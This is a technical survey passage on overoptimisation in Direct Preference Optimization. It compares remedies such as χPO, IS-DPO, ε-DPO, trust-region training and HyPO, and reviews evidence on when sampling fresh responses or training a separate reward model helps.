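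If displacement is catastrophic, fixing the preference pairs is the best first step. Replacing a pair of two refusals with a pair containing one refusal and one harmful answer gives DPO the necessary contrast, whereas a penalty only limits the damage from a poor pair. If better pairs aren't available, N-DPO is a reasonable method to test next for chat, and DPOP is worth trying when preserving existing knowledge matters more than improving conversation.

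## Adding stronger limits on drift from the reference model

Protecting the preferred responses doesn't stop the policy from drifting towards responses that nobody compared. A smaller KL budget, through a larger β or an earlier stop, limits this drift but blocks improvements along with mistakes.

Suppose the reference model writes a certain response once in 1,000 attempts, and the learned reward for that response is 1 higher than for every other response. The ideal policy writes it 0.7% of the time at β = 0.5 and 96% at β = 0.1, where the limit on drift is looser. The tighter limit misses nearly all of the possible gain if the reward is right, but the looser one makes a rare mistake the model's usual answer if the reward is wrong.

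### Why a KL penalty is weak against rare responses

KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref, so doubling the ratio adds 0.69 to the log-ratio whether it goes from 1 to 2 or from 500 to 1,000. If a policy produces a response half the time and the reference model produces it 0.1% of the time, the ratio for that response is 500, but the policy's KL divergence can be as low as 2.8. At β = 0.1, the penalty is then 0.28. If the response's reward is 1 too high, the policy appears to gain 0.5 from the error, which is more than the penalty.

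Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose adding the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which is half the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over the reference model's responses. It equals 125 for the same policy, so the penalty at β = 0.1 would be 12.5. They choose this measure because it limits how badly an error in the learned reward can mislead the policy. In simplified form:

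```
average error under π  ≤  √( C · mean squared error under π_ref )

C = average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own responses
```

If the reward is wrong by 1 on the rare response and right everywhere else, its mean squared error under the reference model is only 0.001. But C is 250, so the bound is 0.5, which equals the reward's average error under the policy. A reward can therefore look accurate on the reference model's responses and still be badly wrong on the policy's.

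### χPO: adding the ratio to its logarithm

Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, replaces the log-ratio in the DPO loss with the ratio plus its logarithm:

```
L_χPO = −log σ( clip[ β · φ( π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) )  −  β · φ( π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) ] )

φ(z) = z + log z
```

The clip keeps the margin between −2R and 2R, where R is the largest possible reward. χPO needs no extra model and almost no extra computation.

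This example sets β = 1 and ignores the normalising term. If a response scores 5 higher than one whose ratio is 1, its ratio under DPO is e⁵, or about 148. Under χPO, its ratio z must satisfy z + log z = 6, which gives about 4.5.

| Score lead divided by β | −5 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio under DPO | 0.007 | 2.7 | 148 | 22,000 | 5 × 10²¹ |
| Ratio under χPO | 0.018 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 8.8 | 47 |

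χPO limits rises far more than falls. In the earlier pair where both responses lost probability, the log-ratios were −10 and −28. Both ratios are almost zero, so χPO's loss is practically the same as DPO's. The new loss also doesn't determine how much probability goes to unseen responses. In the earlier example with an unjudged response y3, whatever share y3 receives, some division of the rest between y1 and y2 still fits the pair.

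### What the χPO guarantee assumes

Huang and colleagues prove that, with enough data, χPO does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. The larger a policy's C, the more pairs are needed to match it. C is 2 for a policy that always writes a response the reference model writes half the time, and 1,000 for one that always writes the rare response above. The number of pairs DPO needs can depend on the worst-covered policy the network can represent, even when the data cover the best policy well.

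The proof has four main assumptions:

- Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, with bounded rewards.
- The reference model wrote both responses in each pair, independently.
- The network can represent the ideal χPO policy.
- Differences in implicit reward stay bounded for every policy under consideration and every pair of responses, including unseen ones.

The last assumption limits how much the probability of an unseen response can rise. Huang and colleagues point out that the ideal χPO policy satisfies such a limit, so one could exclude every policy that doesn't. Ordinary training doesn't exclude these policies, and the clip applies only to pairs in the training data. The bound on the error also grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and the best β depends on unobservable quantities.

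The second assumption often fails too. UltraFeedback's responses came from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, whose probabilities are unavailable, as Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. Their alternative, PEPO, splits the preference pairs into separate subsets and trains a small adapter on each with a DPO-like loss. During generation, it favours responses that are likely under all the resulting policies. If three policies give a response probabilities of 30%, 25% and 1%, its weight is based on the 1%, apart from a correction for each policy's scale.

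Barla and colleagues prove a guarantee similar to χPO's without assumptions about who wrote the responses, but only for a finite table of prompts and responses. They report consistent gains over DPO on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and good results on Yi-34B. The main drawback is the compute needed for generation, because several policies have to score each answer.

### Testing χPO

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses. The reference model writes A 50% of the time, G and B 5% each, and D 40%. The true rewards are 0.5 for A, 1 for G, and 0 for B and D. With ten pairs, there is a 12% chance that G and B never appear. A learner choosing between the true rewards and a version that swaps G and B then has no evidence either way. If it picks the wrong version, the ideal policies at β = 0.1 are:

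| | Writes A | Writes B | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 5% | 0.30 |
| DPO | 6% | 94% | 0.03 |
| χPO | 72% | 26% | 0.36 |

With the best β for each method, the expected reward would be about 0.34 for DPO and 0.37 for χPO. χPO's advantage in this small example therefore comes mostly from being less sensitive to a badly chosen β. With more data and rarer G and B, χPO's expected reward approaches that of always writing A much faster than DPO's does.

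The language model results look similar. Huang and colleagues trained Pythia 1B on Reddit summaries with three random seeds per setting and used GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows win rates at the end of each run.

| β | Passes over the data | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
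| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

At β = 0.05, χPO still declined, but later. At β = 0.005, it didn't clearly decline, but its win rates were lower than after one pass at β = 0.05. The best scores for the two methods differed by less than the standard error.

Comparing χPO and DPO at the same β also favours χPO in this test. Near a ratio of 1, a small change in the log-ratio changes φ by twice as much, so for small movements χPO at β = 0.05 behaves like DPO at β = 0.1. This can't explain DPO's collapse at β = 0.005, but a fair sweep should give DPO larger values of β than χPO.

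### IS-DPO: ignoring responses the policy no longer writes

Nguyen and colleagues try to correct the mismatch between the stored responses and the policy's own. Their method, IS-DPO, uses importance sampling, which estimates an average over one distribution from samples of another by reweighting them. It multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by

```
w = min( [ π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ] · [ π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ],  ε )
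```

The cap ε stops a few pairs from dominating training. The paper's formula uses "max", but its text describes a cap, so anyone implementing the method should check this line. The weight uses log-probabilities that DPO already computes, so it adds little computation.

In the pair where both responses became less likely, the log-ratios of −10 and −28 give a weight of e⁻³⁸, so the pair no longer affects the model. In the alternative where the preferred response became more likely, the log-ratios of +10 and −8 give a weight of e², or 7.4, which a cap would reduce to 2.7.

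If the reference model wrote the pairs and the cap is removed, the weighted loss has the same average as the DPO loss on fresh responses from the policy. But reweighting adds no information about responses that aren't in the dataset. Nguyen and colleagues observed that the average ratio fell during training, so fewer pairs had much influence. They describe this as a form of early stopping that needs no evaluation set.

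In the Llama 3.2 3B summarisation runs described earlier, IS-DPO and χPO avoided the decline that most methods showed at β = 0.01. IS-DPO's KL stayed much lower than that of the declining methods, and its square root settled at about 5.5. At β = 0.1, IS-DPO had both a higher KL and a higher win rate than the other methods.

The cap may therefore control drift as much as β does. Raising the cap generally increased KL, and the best value tested, log ε = 1 (ε ≈ 2.7), gave a win rate of about 92%. IS-DPO thus requires less searching for a stopping point, but ε has to be tuned instead.

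Nguyen and colleagues also tested dialogue and general chat after one pass at β = 0.05. The Helpful and Harmless columns show win rates against the dataset's preferred responses.

| Method | Helpful and Harmless, reward model | Helpful and Harmless, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% | 5.8% | 5.39 |
| DPO with supervised term | 81.5% | 66.5% | 5.8% | 5.29 |
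| χPO | 81.3% | 67.2% | 6.9% | 5.09 |
| IS-DPO | 84.6% | 74.0% | 6.3% | 5.44 |

IS-DPO beat DPO on every test, but by only 0.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.05 on MT-Bench. The same comparison also tested χPO independently. Although χPO had resisted overoptimisation on summaries, it did worse than DPO on three of the four measures at this ordinary setting.

### ε-DPO: a separate β for each pair

Lee and colleagues adjust the limit instead of always tightening it. As described earlier, ε-DPO chooses β separately for each pair, either keeping the current value or moving to one of two nearby ones:

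```
lower β  = β / (1 + ε)
higher β = β / (1 − ε)
```

This ε is a step size, unrelated to the cap in IS-DPO. The main experiments use ε = 0.01, so each choice changes β by about 1%.

These changes can accumulate, because the average of the selected values becomes the starting β for the next step. One pass over UltraFeedback takes about 480 steps at a batch size of 128. If the rule selected the lower value for every pair at every step, β would fall to less than a hundredth of its original value. The rule doesn't prevent this, so β is worth logging during training.

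A higher β for a pair reduces DPO's target gap, but it also strengthens the update while the margin is near zero. Lee and colleagues say ε-DPO gives confusing examples a stronger training signal, which is a different aim from restricting drift.

The method needs no extra passes through either model. However, it uses the reference model's scores for every token in the vocabulary, whereas DPO needs only the log-probabilities of the stored responses. Precomputing the reference scores would therefore take much more storage.

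The gains depend on the benchmark. With Llama 3 8B, ε-DPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and by 4.1 points on Arena-Hard, but both scored 8.0 on MT-Bench. Lee and colleagues also trained Gemma 2 2B on the Helpful and Harmless data at four values of β, and ε-DPO's best win rate was higher than DPO's. They didn't test whether quality eventually falls over several passes through the data.

### Trust-region training: moving the reference model

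Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, allow more total drift but limit each stage of it. They keep the DPO, IPO or KTO loss and update the reference model during training, in one of two ways:

```
soft update, at every step:     reference ← α · policy + (1 − α) · reference
hard update, every τ steps:     reference ← policy
```

The soft update averages the two models' parameters. The trust-region versions are called TR-DPO, TR-IPO and TR-KTO.

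As DPO's margins grow, its gradient updates shrink and the loss surface flattens. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that once the responses in the training data have started to lose probability, this makes the decline hard to reverse. A hard update of the reference model resets every margin to zero, which returns the gradient updates to their original size.

Updating the reference also resets the limit on drift. If 80% of judges prefer a response, the DPO target at β = 0.1 is a log-ratio gap of 13.9 from the current reference. If the policy reaches that gap, is copied into the reference and reaches the gap again, the total is 27.7, which corresponds to a 94% preference with the original model as the reference. Total drift therefore depends on the number of updates as well as β. With soft updates at α = 0.6, the original model's share of the reference falls to 1% after five steps.

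Training on UltraFeedback took 3–4% longer for DPO, 3–7% longer for IPO and 4–7% longer for KTO. The reference model also has to stay in memory, because its log-probabilities can't be computed in advance.

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested all three versions with Llama 3 8B. The base model had first learned to imitate UltraChat answers, and the instruct model was Meta's chat version. The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates with α = 0.8 and τ = 32.

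| Model and loss | Fixed reference | Soft updates | Hard updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, DPO | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| Base, IPO | 14.4% | 29.5% | 28.1% |
| Base, KTO | 14.2% | 14.7% | 16.5% |
| Instruct, DPO | 40.3% | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Instruct, IPO | 35.6% | 43.6% | 42.6% |
| Instruct, KTO | 33.1% | 37.9% | 41.3% |

The gains for DPO and IPO on the base model are large, but these update settings were the best of those tried for the two losses on the same benchmark, and the scores with a fixed reference came from another paper. On Arena-Hard, no gain exceeded 5.4 points, and TR-DPO with hard updates scored 0.2 points lower than DPO on the instruct model.

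In the Pythia 6.9-billion-parameter experiments on Reddit summaries, TR-DPO with τ = 512 won 49.4% of comparisons with DPO and lost 41.0%. TR-KTO won 50.8% against KTO and lost 35.8%. But the stated dataset and batch size give only about 573 training steps, so the reference model would have changed once, about 60 steps before the end. Such a late change seems unlikely to have so large an effect.

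TR-KTO was also very sensitive to the update interval, τ. On the Helpful and Harmless data with Pythia 2.8B, it beat KTO by 40.4% to 33.6% at τ = 512 but lost by 79.0% to 11.8% at τ = 1,024. Anyone using this method has to tune τ as carefully as β.

### What the trust-region baselines show about KTO

Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted quality against KL for Pythia 2.8B at several values of β. GPT-4 scored answers to 150 provocative prompts for coherence, correctness, detail, helpfulness and harmlessness. With a fixed reference, DPO, IPO and KTO all eventually lost quality as KL rose. The trust-region versions reached higher peaks and kept their quality at larger KL.

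KTO gave a different result on the toy 27-sequence problem described earlier. Across 100 random seeds, DPO and IPO moved probability to sequences outside the training pair, while KTO moved it to the preferred sequence. The Pythia result and Guo and colleagues' run at β = 0.1 show that this protection doesn't carry over reliably to language models.

### Comparing the four remedies

All four papers measure KL from the fixed starting model. This matters most for trust-region training, where KL from the current reference would drop to zero after every hard update. If three stages raise a response's log-ratio by 4, 5 and 3, the total is 12, but measuring from the current reference would give only 3 at the end of the third stage. The absolute KL values aren't comparable across the papers. Gorbatovski and colleagues' values stay below about 0.5, which suggests an average per token, while Nguyen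 and colleagues' runs reach about 30 per response.

| Method | Does the decline disappear? | Is the peak higher than DPO's? | Outside test |
|---|---|---|---|
| χPO | Later at β = 0.05, no clear decline at β = 0.005 | Not clearly | Nguyen and colleagues: no decline on summaries, mixed results on chat |
| IS-DPO | No decline within two passes | Yes, in the authors' tests | None known |
| ε-DPO | Not tested over several passes | Yes on two chat benchmarks, equal on MT-Bench with Llama 3 | None known |
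| Trust-region training | Comes later, at higher KL | Usually, with tuned updates | Lee and colleagues: less quality for the same KL than ε-DPO |

Lee and colleagues found that TR-DPO, which uses trust-region training, drifted further than DPO and ε-DPO and couldn't match ε-DPO's quality at the same KL. Their test is limited because ε-DPO is their own method, and because they used τ = 128 for TR-DPO's hard updates, a setting at which Gorbatovski and colleagues had found TR-DPO no better than DPO on the same kind of data.

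None of these studies establishes that a stronger limit beats DPO with a well-chosen β and stopping point. Huang and colleagues' main comparison uses final checkpoints, although their training curves show DPO peaking about halfway through the first pass through the training data. A fair test would pick the best checkpoint of each method on one set of prompts and compare them on another, with the same number of trial runs for each method.

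χPO is the easiest of the four to try, and it makes most sense when the starting model wrote the responses and there is no reliable judge for choosing a checkpoint. IS-DPO suits the same kind of data but adds a cap to tune. ε-DPO and trust-region training are better suited to projects that can measure quality during training, because both can loosen the limit as well as tighten it.

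## Deciding when to sample new responses or train a separate reward model

χPO, IS-DPO, ε-DPO and trust-region training still learn only from stored responses. In online training, the current model writes new ones for a judge. The judge is usually a reward model trained on the same preference pairs, so it brings in no new human opinions. Even so, online training has beaten offline training in most direct comparisons, by anything from less than 1 point to about 30.

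### What the data have to cover

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) explain the difference through coverage. They assume that the compared responses were sampled from the reference model. Global coverage means that π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) stays below a constant for all prompts and responses, and for every policy the network could learn. Local coverage requires this only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

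Let ε be the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's responses. If preferences follow Bradley-Terry with bounded rewards, each method falls short of the best possible policy by at most an amount of order

```
offline DPO:          C_global · √ε
two-stage training:   C_local · √ε
```

Two-stage training needs only local coverage because its KL penalty applies to the policy's own responses. The final policy must do at least as well as the reference model on reward minus β·KL, so β·KL can't exceed the gain in reward. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, that gain is at most 2R, so the KL is at most 2R/β. Developers routinely clip or normalise reward scores, but DPO's implicit reward has no built-in limit.

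Either constant can be large. There are about 10^500 possible 100-token responses, so the reference model must give at least one of them a probability of 10^−500 or less. If the network could learn to write that response every time, the global constant would be at least 10^500. The local constant can also be large, because with R = 1 and β = 0.1 the local condition allows a KL of up to 20, and even a much smaller KL permits large ratios for individual responses. The theory shows which method needs less from its data, but it doesn't predict the size of the gap.

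### A perfect fit with unlimited drift

Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail without global coverage, using three responses of which the reference model writes only two. For example, suppose the reference model writes each of those two half the time, β is 0.1, and the ideal policy writes them 60% and 40% of the time. Their rewards are then 0.018 and −0.022.

Suppose DPO learns implicit rewards that are both 0.01 too low. The difference between them is still right, so the loss is at its minimum. But the two probabilities drop to 54.3% and 36.2%, and the other 9.5% goes to the third response. The reference model gives that response zero probability, so the KL divergence is infinite.

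Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave a similar example earlier, in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, but in theirs one response always wins, a case DPO already handles badly. Song and colleagues show that the problem remains when preferences are not unanimous and the implicit rewards are almost correct. They prove a matching result for IPO, whose loss can be at its exact minimum while the KL is infinite.

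A real language model assigns every response a nonzero probability, so the KL is finite. If the reference model assigned the third response a probability of 10^−20, the KL would be about 4.1, compared with 0.02 for the ideal policy.

Moving probability to unseen responses can also be useful. In another of their examples, a model scores three responses using the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and initially gives each a probability of one third. Suppose the data rank the second response above the first. Training might then change the probabilities to 9%, 24% and 67%, so the preferred response becomes less likely and the unseen third response gains the most. This is good if the third response is the best and bad if it is the worst, but the preference pairs are the same in both cases.

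### HyPO: a KL penalty on new responses

Song and colleagues' hybrid method, HyPO, adds the missing penalty to DPO:

```
L_HyPO = L_DPO on the stored pairs  +  λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) on new responses
```

At each step of HyPO, the policy generates new responses, and the training code compares their probabilities under the policy and the reference model. These responses don't need preference judgements, so HyPO needs no reward model. In the three-response example, many policies have the same DPO loss, and the added term favours the one closest to the reference model.

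They trained Pythia models on Reddit summaries for one pass over the data, with three random seeds and GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | DPO win rate | HyPO win rate | DPO's KL | HyPO's KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

They also trained the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback. DPO raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 26.0% to 28.4% but lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75. HyPO reached 30.7% and kept MT-Bench at 8.09. A larger β would also have reduced DPO's KL, so part of HyPO's advantage may come from a better-chosen KL limit. On summaries, HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO, so controlling KL on new responses doesn't fully close the gap between DPO and PPO.

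### Offline DPO against PPO

Xu and colleagues found the largest differences when they compared DPO, iterative DPO and PPO on dialogue, safety and programming. Their iterative DPO also uses the latest model as the reference for the next round. The table shows an independent reward model's score for dialogue, the share of safe answers, and the share of programming problems solved.

| Task and model | Imitation only | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
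|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, Llama 2 7B | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety, Llama 2 7B | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| APPS introductory problems, Code Llama 34B | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests, Code Llama 34B | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

When GPT-4 compared dialogue answers directly, PPO beat DPO in 42% of cases and lost in 30%. PPO also beat iterative DPO in 36% of cases and lost in 28%. Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety but gave much less helpful answers.

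In the programming experiments, test cases labelled the programs almost perfectly, so a poor reward model can't explain DPO's failure. But two details weaken the case against DPO. On APPS, when the model wrote no correct program, the researchers used a solution from the dataset as the preferred response, so many pairs included a response the model hadn't written. On CodeContests, DPO scored zero and produced meaningless code, which looks like a collapse in training rather than a limit on what DPO can learn.

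PPO's results also depended heavily on its settings. With a batch size of 64 and no normalisation of the learning signal, the trained model solved 18.0% of the introductory problems, less than half as many as before PPO. Normalisation, larger batches and a slowly updated reference model raised this to 44.4%.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a much smaller difference. They trained Tülu 2 13B with DPO and PPO on the same five preference datasets, using at most 60,908 pairs from each, and tested the models on 11 benchmarks. PPO's average score was 0.7 points higher. It scored 2.9 points higher on programming, 2.3 higher on safety and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness.

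The choice of data mattered far more than the choice between DPO and PPO. Across 14 datasets, the average score after DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 before preference training. Switching from DPO to PPO on the best dataset added only 1.2 points.

A better reward model didn't reliably improve the policy. Training the 13-billion-parameter reward model on a broader mixture of data raised its RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, yet the policy trained with it scored 0.6 points lower on average. Using a 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback raised the policy's school maths score from 53.0% to 58.0%, but its overall average by only 0.6 points.

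### Offline and online training with the same loss

PPO and DPO differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show why one does better. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) therefore used the IPO loss for both online and offline training. An 11-billion-parameter model supplied the true preferences. Offline training used its labels directly, while online training used a 770-million-parameter preference model, trained on those labels, to judge new responses from a policy of the same size.

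The researchers measured quality against KL on summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations. At the same KL, online training generally produced better responses, and its peak quality was higher on all four datasets. The gap was largest on summarisation and helpfulness. If anything, the comparison favoured offline training, because the researchers tried several learning rates, regularisation strengths and training lengths for it but only one setting for online training. Using larger policies, up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap only slowly.

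*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) shows that the benefit of sampling new responses depends on how much the model has to change. In one task, shorter responses were always better, so the best responses were rare under the starting model. Fresher samples made PPO learn faster and reach better results. In another task, the best length was the dataset's average of 203, which the model already produced often, and fresh samples made little difference.

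They also tested DPO on pairs made by sampling several responses from the current model and ranking them with a reward model. This online DPO learned faster and reached better solutions than offline DPO or PPO when short responses were best. All the methods performed about equally when the target was the average length.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ran a similar test on Reddit summaries with Pythia models. They trained a reward model starting from the same checkpoint and using the same pairs as offline DPO. For online DPO, the policy generated 25 summaries per prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the highest and lowest became the new pair. All other training settings stayed the same. Online DPO led by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap stayed about the same when they trained on smaller fractions of the data. A further online round also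 improved a model already trained with DPO, without new human labels.

### How often the model has to write new responses

Sampling from the current policy at every step may not be necessary. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often they copied the current policy's weights to the model that generated the responses. They call training semi-online when they do this only every few steps.

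They also compared DPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method often used to train reasoning models. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. If four responses earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so GRPO raises the probability of the first with a weight of 0.75 and lowers the probability of each of the others with a weight of 0.25.

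All runs started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One set trained on maths using an automatic answer checker, and another trained on chat using an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The table shows scores in percent, with length-corrected win rates for AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Policy copied | MATH-500, after maths training | AlpacaEval 2, after chat training | Arena-Hard, after chat training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
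| None | – | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | only at the start | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | every 100 steps | 58.9 | unstable | unstable |
| Semi-online DPO | every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | every 5 steps | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | every step | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | every step | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

On maths, copying the policy every 100 steps worked as well as copying it every step. Chat needed more frequent updates. With copying every 10 steps, semi-online DPO closed 95% of the gap between offline and online DPO on AlpacaEval 2, but only 39% on Arena-Hard. With copying every 5 steps, it closed 95% of the Arena-Hard gap. The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts, so 32 steps made a full pass over the data.

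### Three possible causes of the gap

Online training may do better because it uses newly sampled responses, because it uses a separate reward model, or because reinforcement learning is a better algorithm than DPO. Each experiment below mainly changes one of these factors.

| What changes | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Freshness | Lanchantin and colleagues: offline against online DPO, with the same judge | Online gains 5 points on maths and 30 on AlpacaEval 2 |
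| Freshness | Tang and colleagues: the responses from an online run, shuffled and reused offline | Little improvement over ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena |
| Reward model | Swamy and colleagues: reward-model labels against direct labels, with responses from the starting model | About equal after one round |
| Algorithm | Lanchantin and colleagues: online DPO against GRPO | Similar overall |
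| Algorithm | Xu and colleagues: iterative DPO against PPO on programming | PPO much better |

The evidence is strongest for sampling new responses. Lanchantin and colleagues compared offline and online runs that used the same judge, and the starting model had written the offline responses. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of new responses, because some runs also updated the reference model, which loosens the limit on drift.

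The shuffling experiment by Tang and colleagues separates the effect of fresh responses from the effect of varied ones. They saved every response and label from an online run, then used the same data for offline training in random order. The policy therefore no longer trained on each response at the time when it was likely to generate that response. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which fits the success of semi-online DPO.

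The role of the reward model is less clear. Swamy and colleagues argue that it matters because judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a simple rule from limited data, and online training then searches only for policies that score well under such rules. They predicted that the advantage of online training with a reward model would disappear when judging was as hard as writing. It shrank to about 1 percentage point for two-word summaries and vanished when summaries were scored with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary.

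Both results have other possible explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so stored pairs cover a larger share of them. A reward model also can't calculate ROUGE-L reliably without seeing the human summary, so its scores may have been inaccurate. In the same study, however, separate reward models predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did, and Zhang's 2026 experiments also favoured a separate preference model. The main practical benefit of a separate model may be that it can label new responses at little cost once the human labels run out.

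The evidence that changing the algorithm helps is the least consistent. PPO was clearly better on programming, but online DPO matched GRPO on maths and outperformed PPO on Tajwar and colleagues' length tasks. When an offline DPO run stops improving, training on newly sampled responses is therefore a better first step than replacing the loss.

### When offline training is enough

Offline DPO needs much less compute. Sampling 25 responses for each of 60,000 prompts produces 1.5 million responses to score in a single round. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 H200 GPUs to train a policy with only 8 billion parameters, and at least 8 more to generate responses. Semi-online DPO makes generation easier to organise, because it can generate all the responses for the next few steps in parallel.

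Online training is also easier to destabilise. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO runs suddenly diverge, and reduced the problem by increasing epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser that limits updates when gradients are tiny. On maths, keeping the reference model fixed made responses more likely to suddenly become very short and less accurate. All the maths runs that sampled from an updated policy also lost much of the variety in their next-token choices. Adding a term to preserve that variety didn't reliably prevent this.

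Better offline data can recover much of the gain. In Xu and colleagues' safety experiments, DPO gave safe answers only 55.4% of the time. Training the model to imitate the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised this to 71.8%. Removing pairs with two unsafe responses raised it to 80.8%, and also removing pairs with two safe responses raised it to 95.8%. PPO reached 99.5%. But the last filter made the answers much less helpful, so it is suitable only if safety matters more than helpfulness or if the model learns helpfulness from other data.

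The source of the responses matters as well as their quality. Tang and colleagues trained a model offline on pairs written entirely by a strong online-trained policy, and the model barely improved. Pairs in which the starting model had written at least one response worked better. Data from other models can still help, since Geng and colleagues improved an 8-billion-parameter model with pairs from two smaller ones. But it is sensible to add a sample of the model's own responses to any offline dataset.

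### How online training exploits its judge

Policies trained on newly sampled responses can still overoptimise. In all four of Tang and colleagues' tasks, the quality of online-trained policies eventually fell as KL increased. The preference model's accuracy also dropped during training, because the policy's responses became less like those the preference model was trained on. Online training fixes poor coverage only if the new responses are still labelled accurately.

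Lanchantin and colleagues saw this happen with length. Their chat reward model favoured long answers, and responses grew longer during online and semi-online training. To address this, they chose checkpoints using a length-adjusted reward, which doesn't change the reward used in training.

Skills that the judge doesn't measure can suffer too. Online DPO on chat alone lowered the model's MATH-500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%, while its chat scores rose sharply. Training on both chat and maths gave 57.3% on MATH-500 and slightly better chat scores than training on chat alone.

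An automatic checker is harder to exploit, but it can still reward bad responses. Lanchantin and colleagues removed multiple-choice problems from their maths data because a model can guess the right option without valid reasoning.

### DPO's place in released models

DPO is now often one stage of a longer training process. The Olmo 3 models of 2025, for example, went through DPO before reinforcement learning. Swamy and colleagues found that online training can improve a DPO-trained model, which supports this order.

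Other developers, such as the LLM-jp-4 team in 2026, still have a judge select DPO pairs in advance. But the boundary between offline and online training is blurred, because a project that samples candidates from its latest model and repeats this step is already running iterative DPO.

Developers of the leading closed models publish much less about preference training than open projects do, so it's unclear how widely they use DPO. In early 2025, Swamy and colleagues observed that the most capable models almost always used a separate reward model and online reinforcement learning, and that reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 also learned from their own responses. DPO's use in open models doesn't show that offline preference training is enough to produce a leading model.

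### Choosing a method

1. Start with a tuned offline DPO run, unless the task has a reliable automatic checker. Include pairs with responses from the starting model, and stop at the best checkpoint. If the result is good enough, or the budget doesn't allow large-scale generation, there is no need to go further.

2. Before going online, test the judge on new responses. Sample about 400 pairs from the DPO checkpoint and have people, or a much stronger judge, label them. Accuracy on the old pairs is not a substitute. If agreement is near 50%, spend the money on new labels instead.

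3. If no judge is good enough but generation is affordable, try HyPO. It can limit drift on new responses, though it can't tell which of them are good.

4. If the judge is reliable, run one more round of DPO on newly sampled and judged pairs. This costs much less than setting up full reinforcement learning. Compare it with another pass over the old data, so that extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. If the new round clearly helps, sample more often. For chat, every 5 or 10 steps is a reasonable first setting.

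5. For maths or programming with a checker, skip the reward model and use semi-online DPO or GRPO from the start. Choose problems that the model sometimes solves, because both methods need right and wrong answers to the same problem. With eight attempts and a 5% success rate, only 34% of problems provide both. At a 50% success rate, 99% do. If semi-online DPO fails to improve a difficult programming task, a well-tuned PPO run is worth the extra cost.

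6. Choose the final checkpoint as for an offline run, with a judge that took no part in training. If the training reward keeps rising while the independent judge's scores fall, return to an earlier checkpoint and relabel some recent responses before training again.
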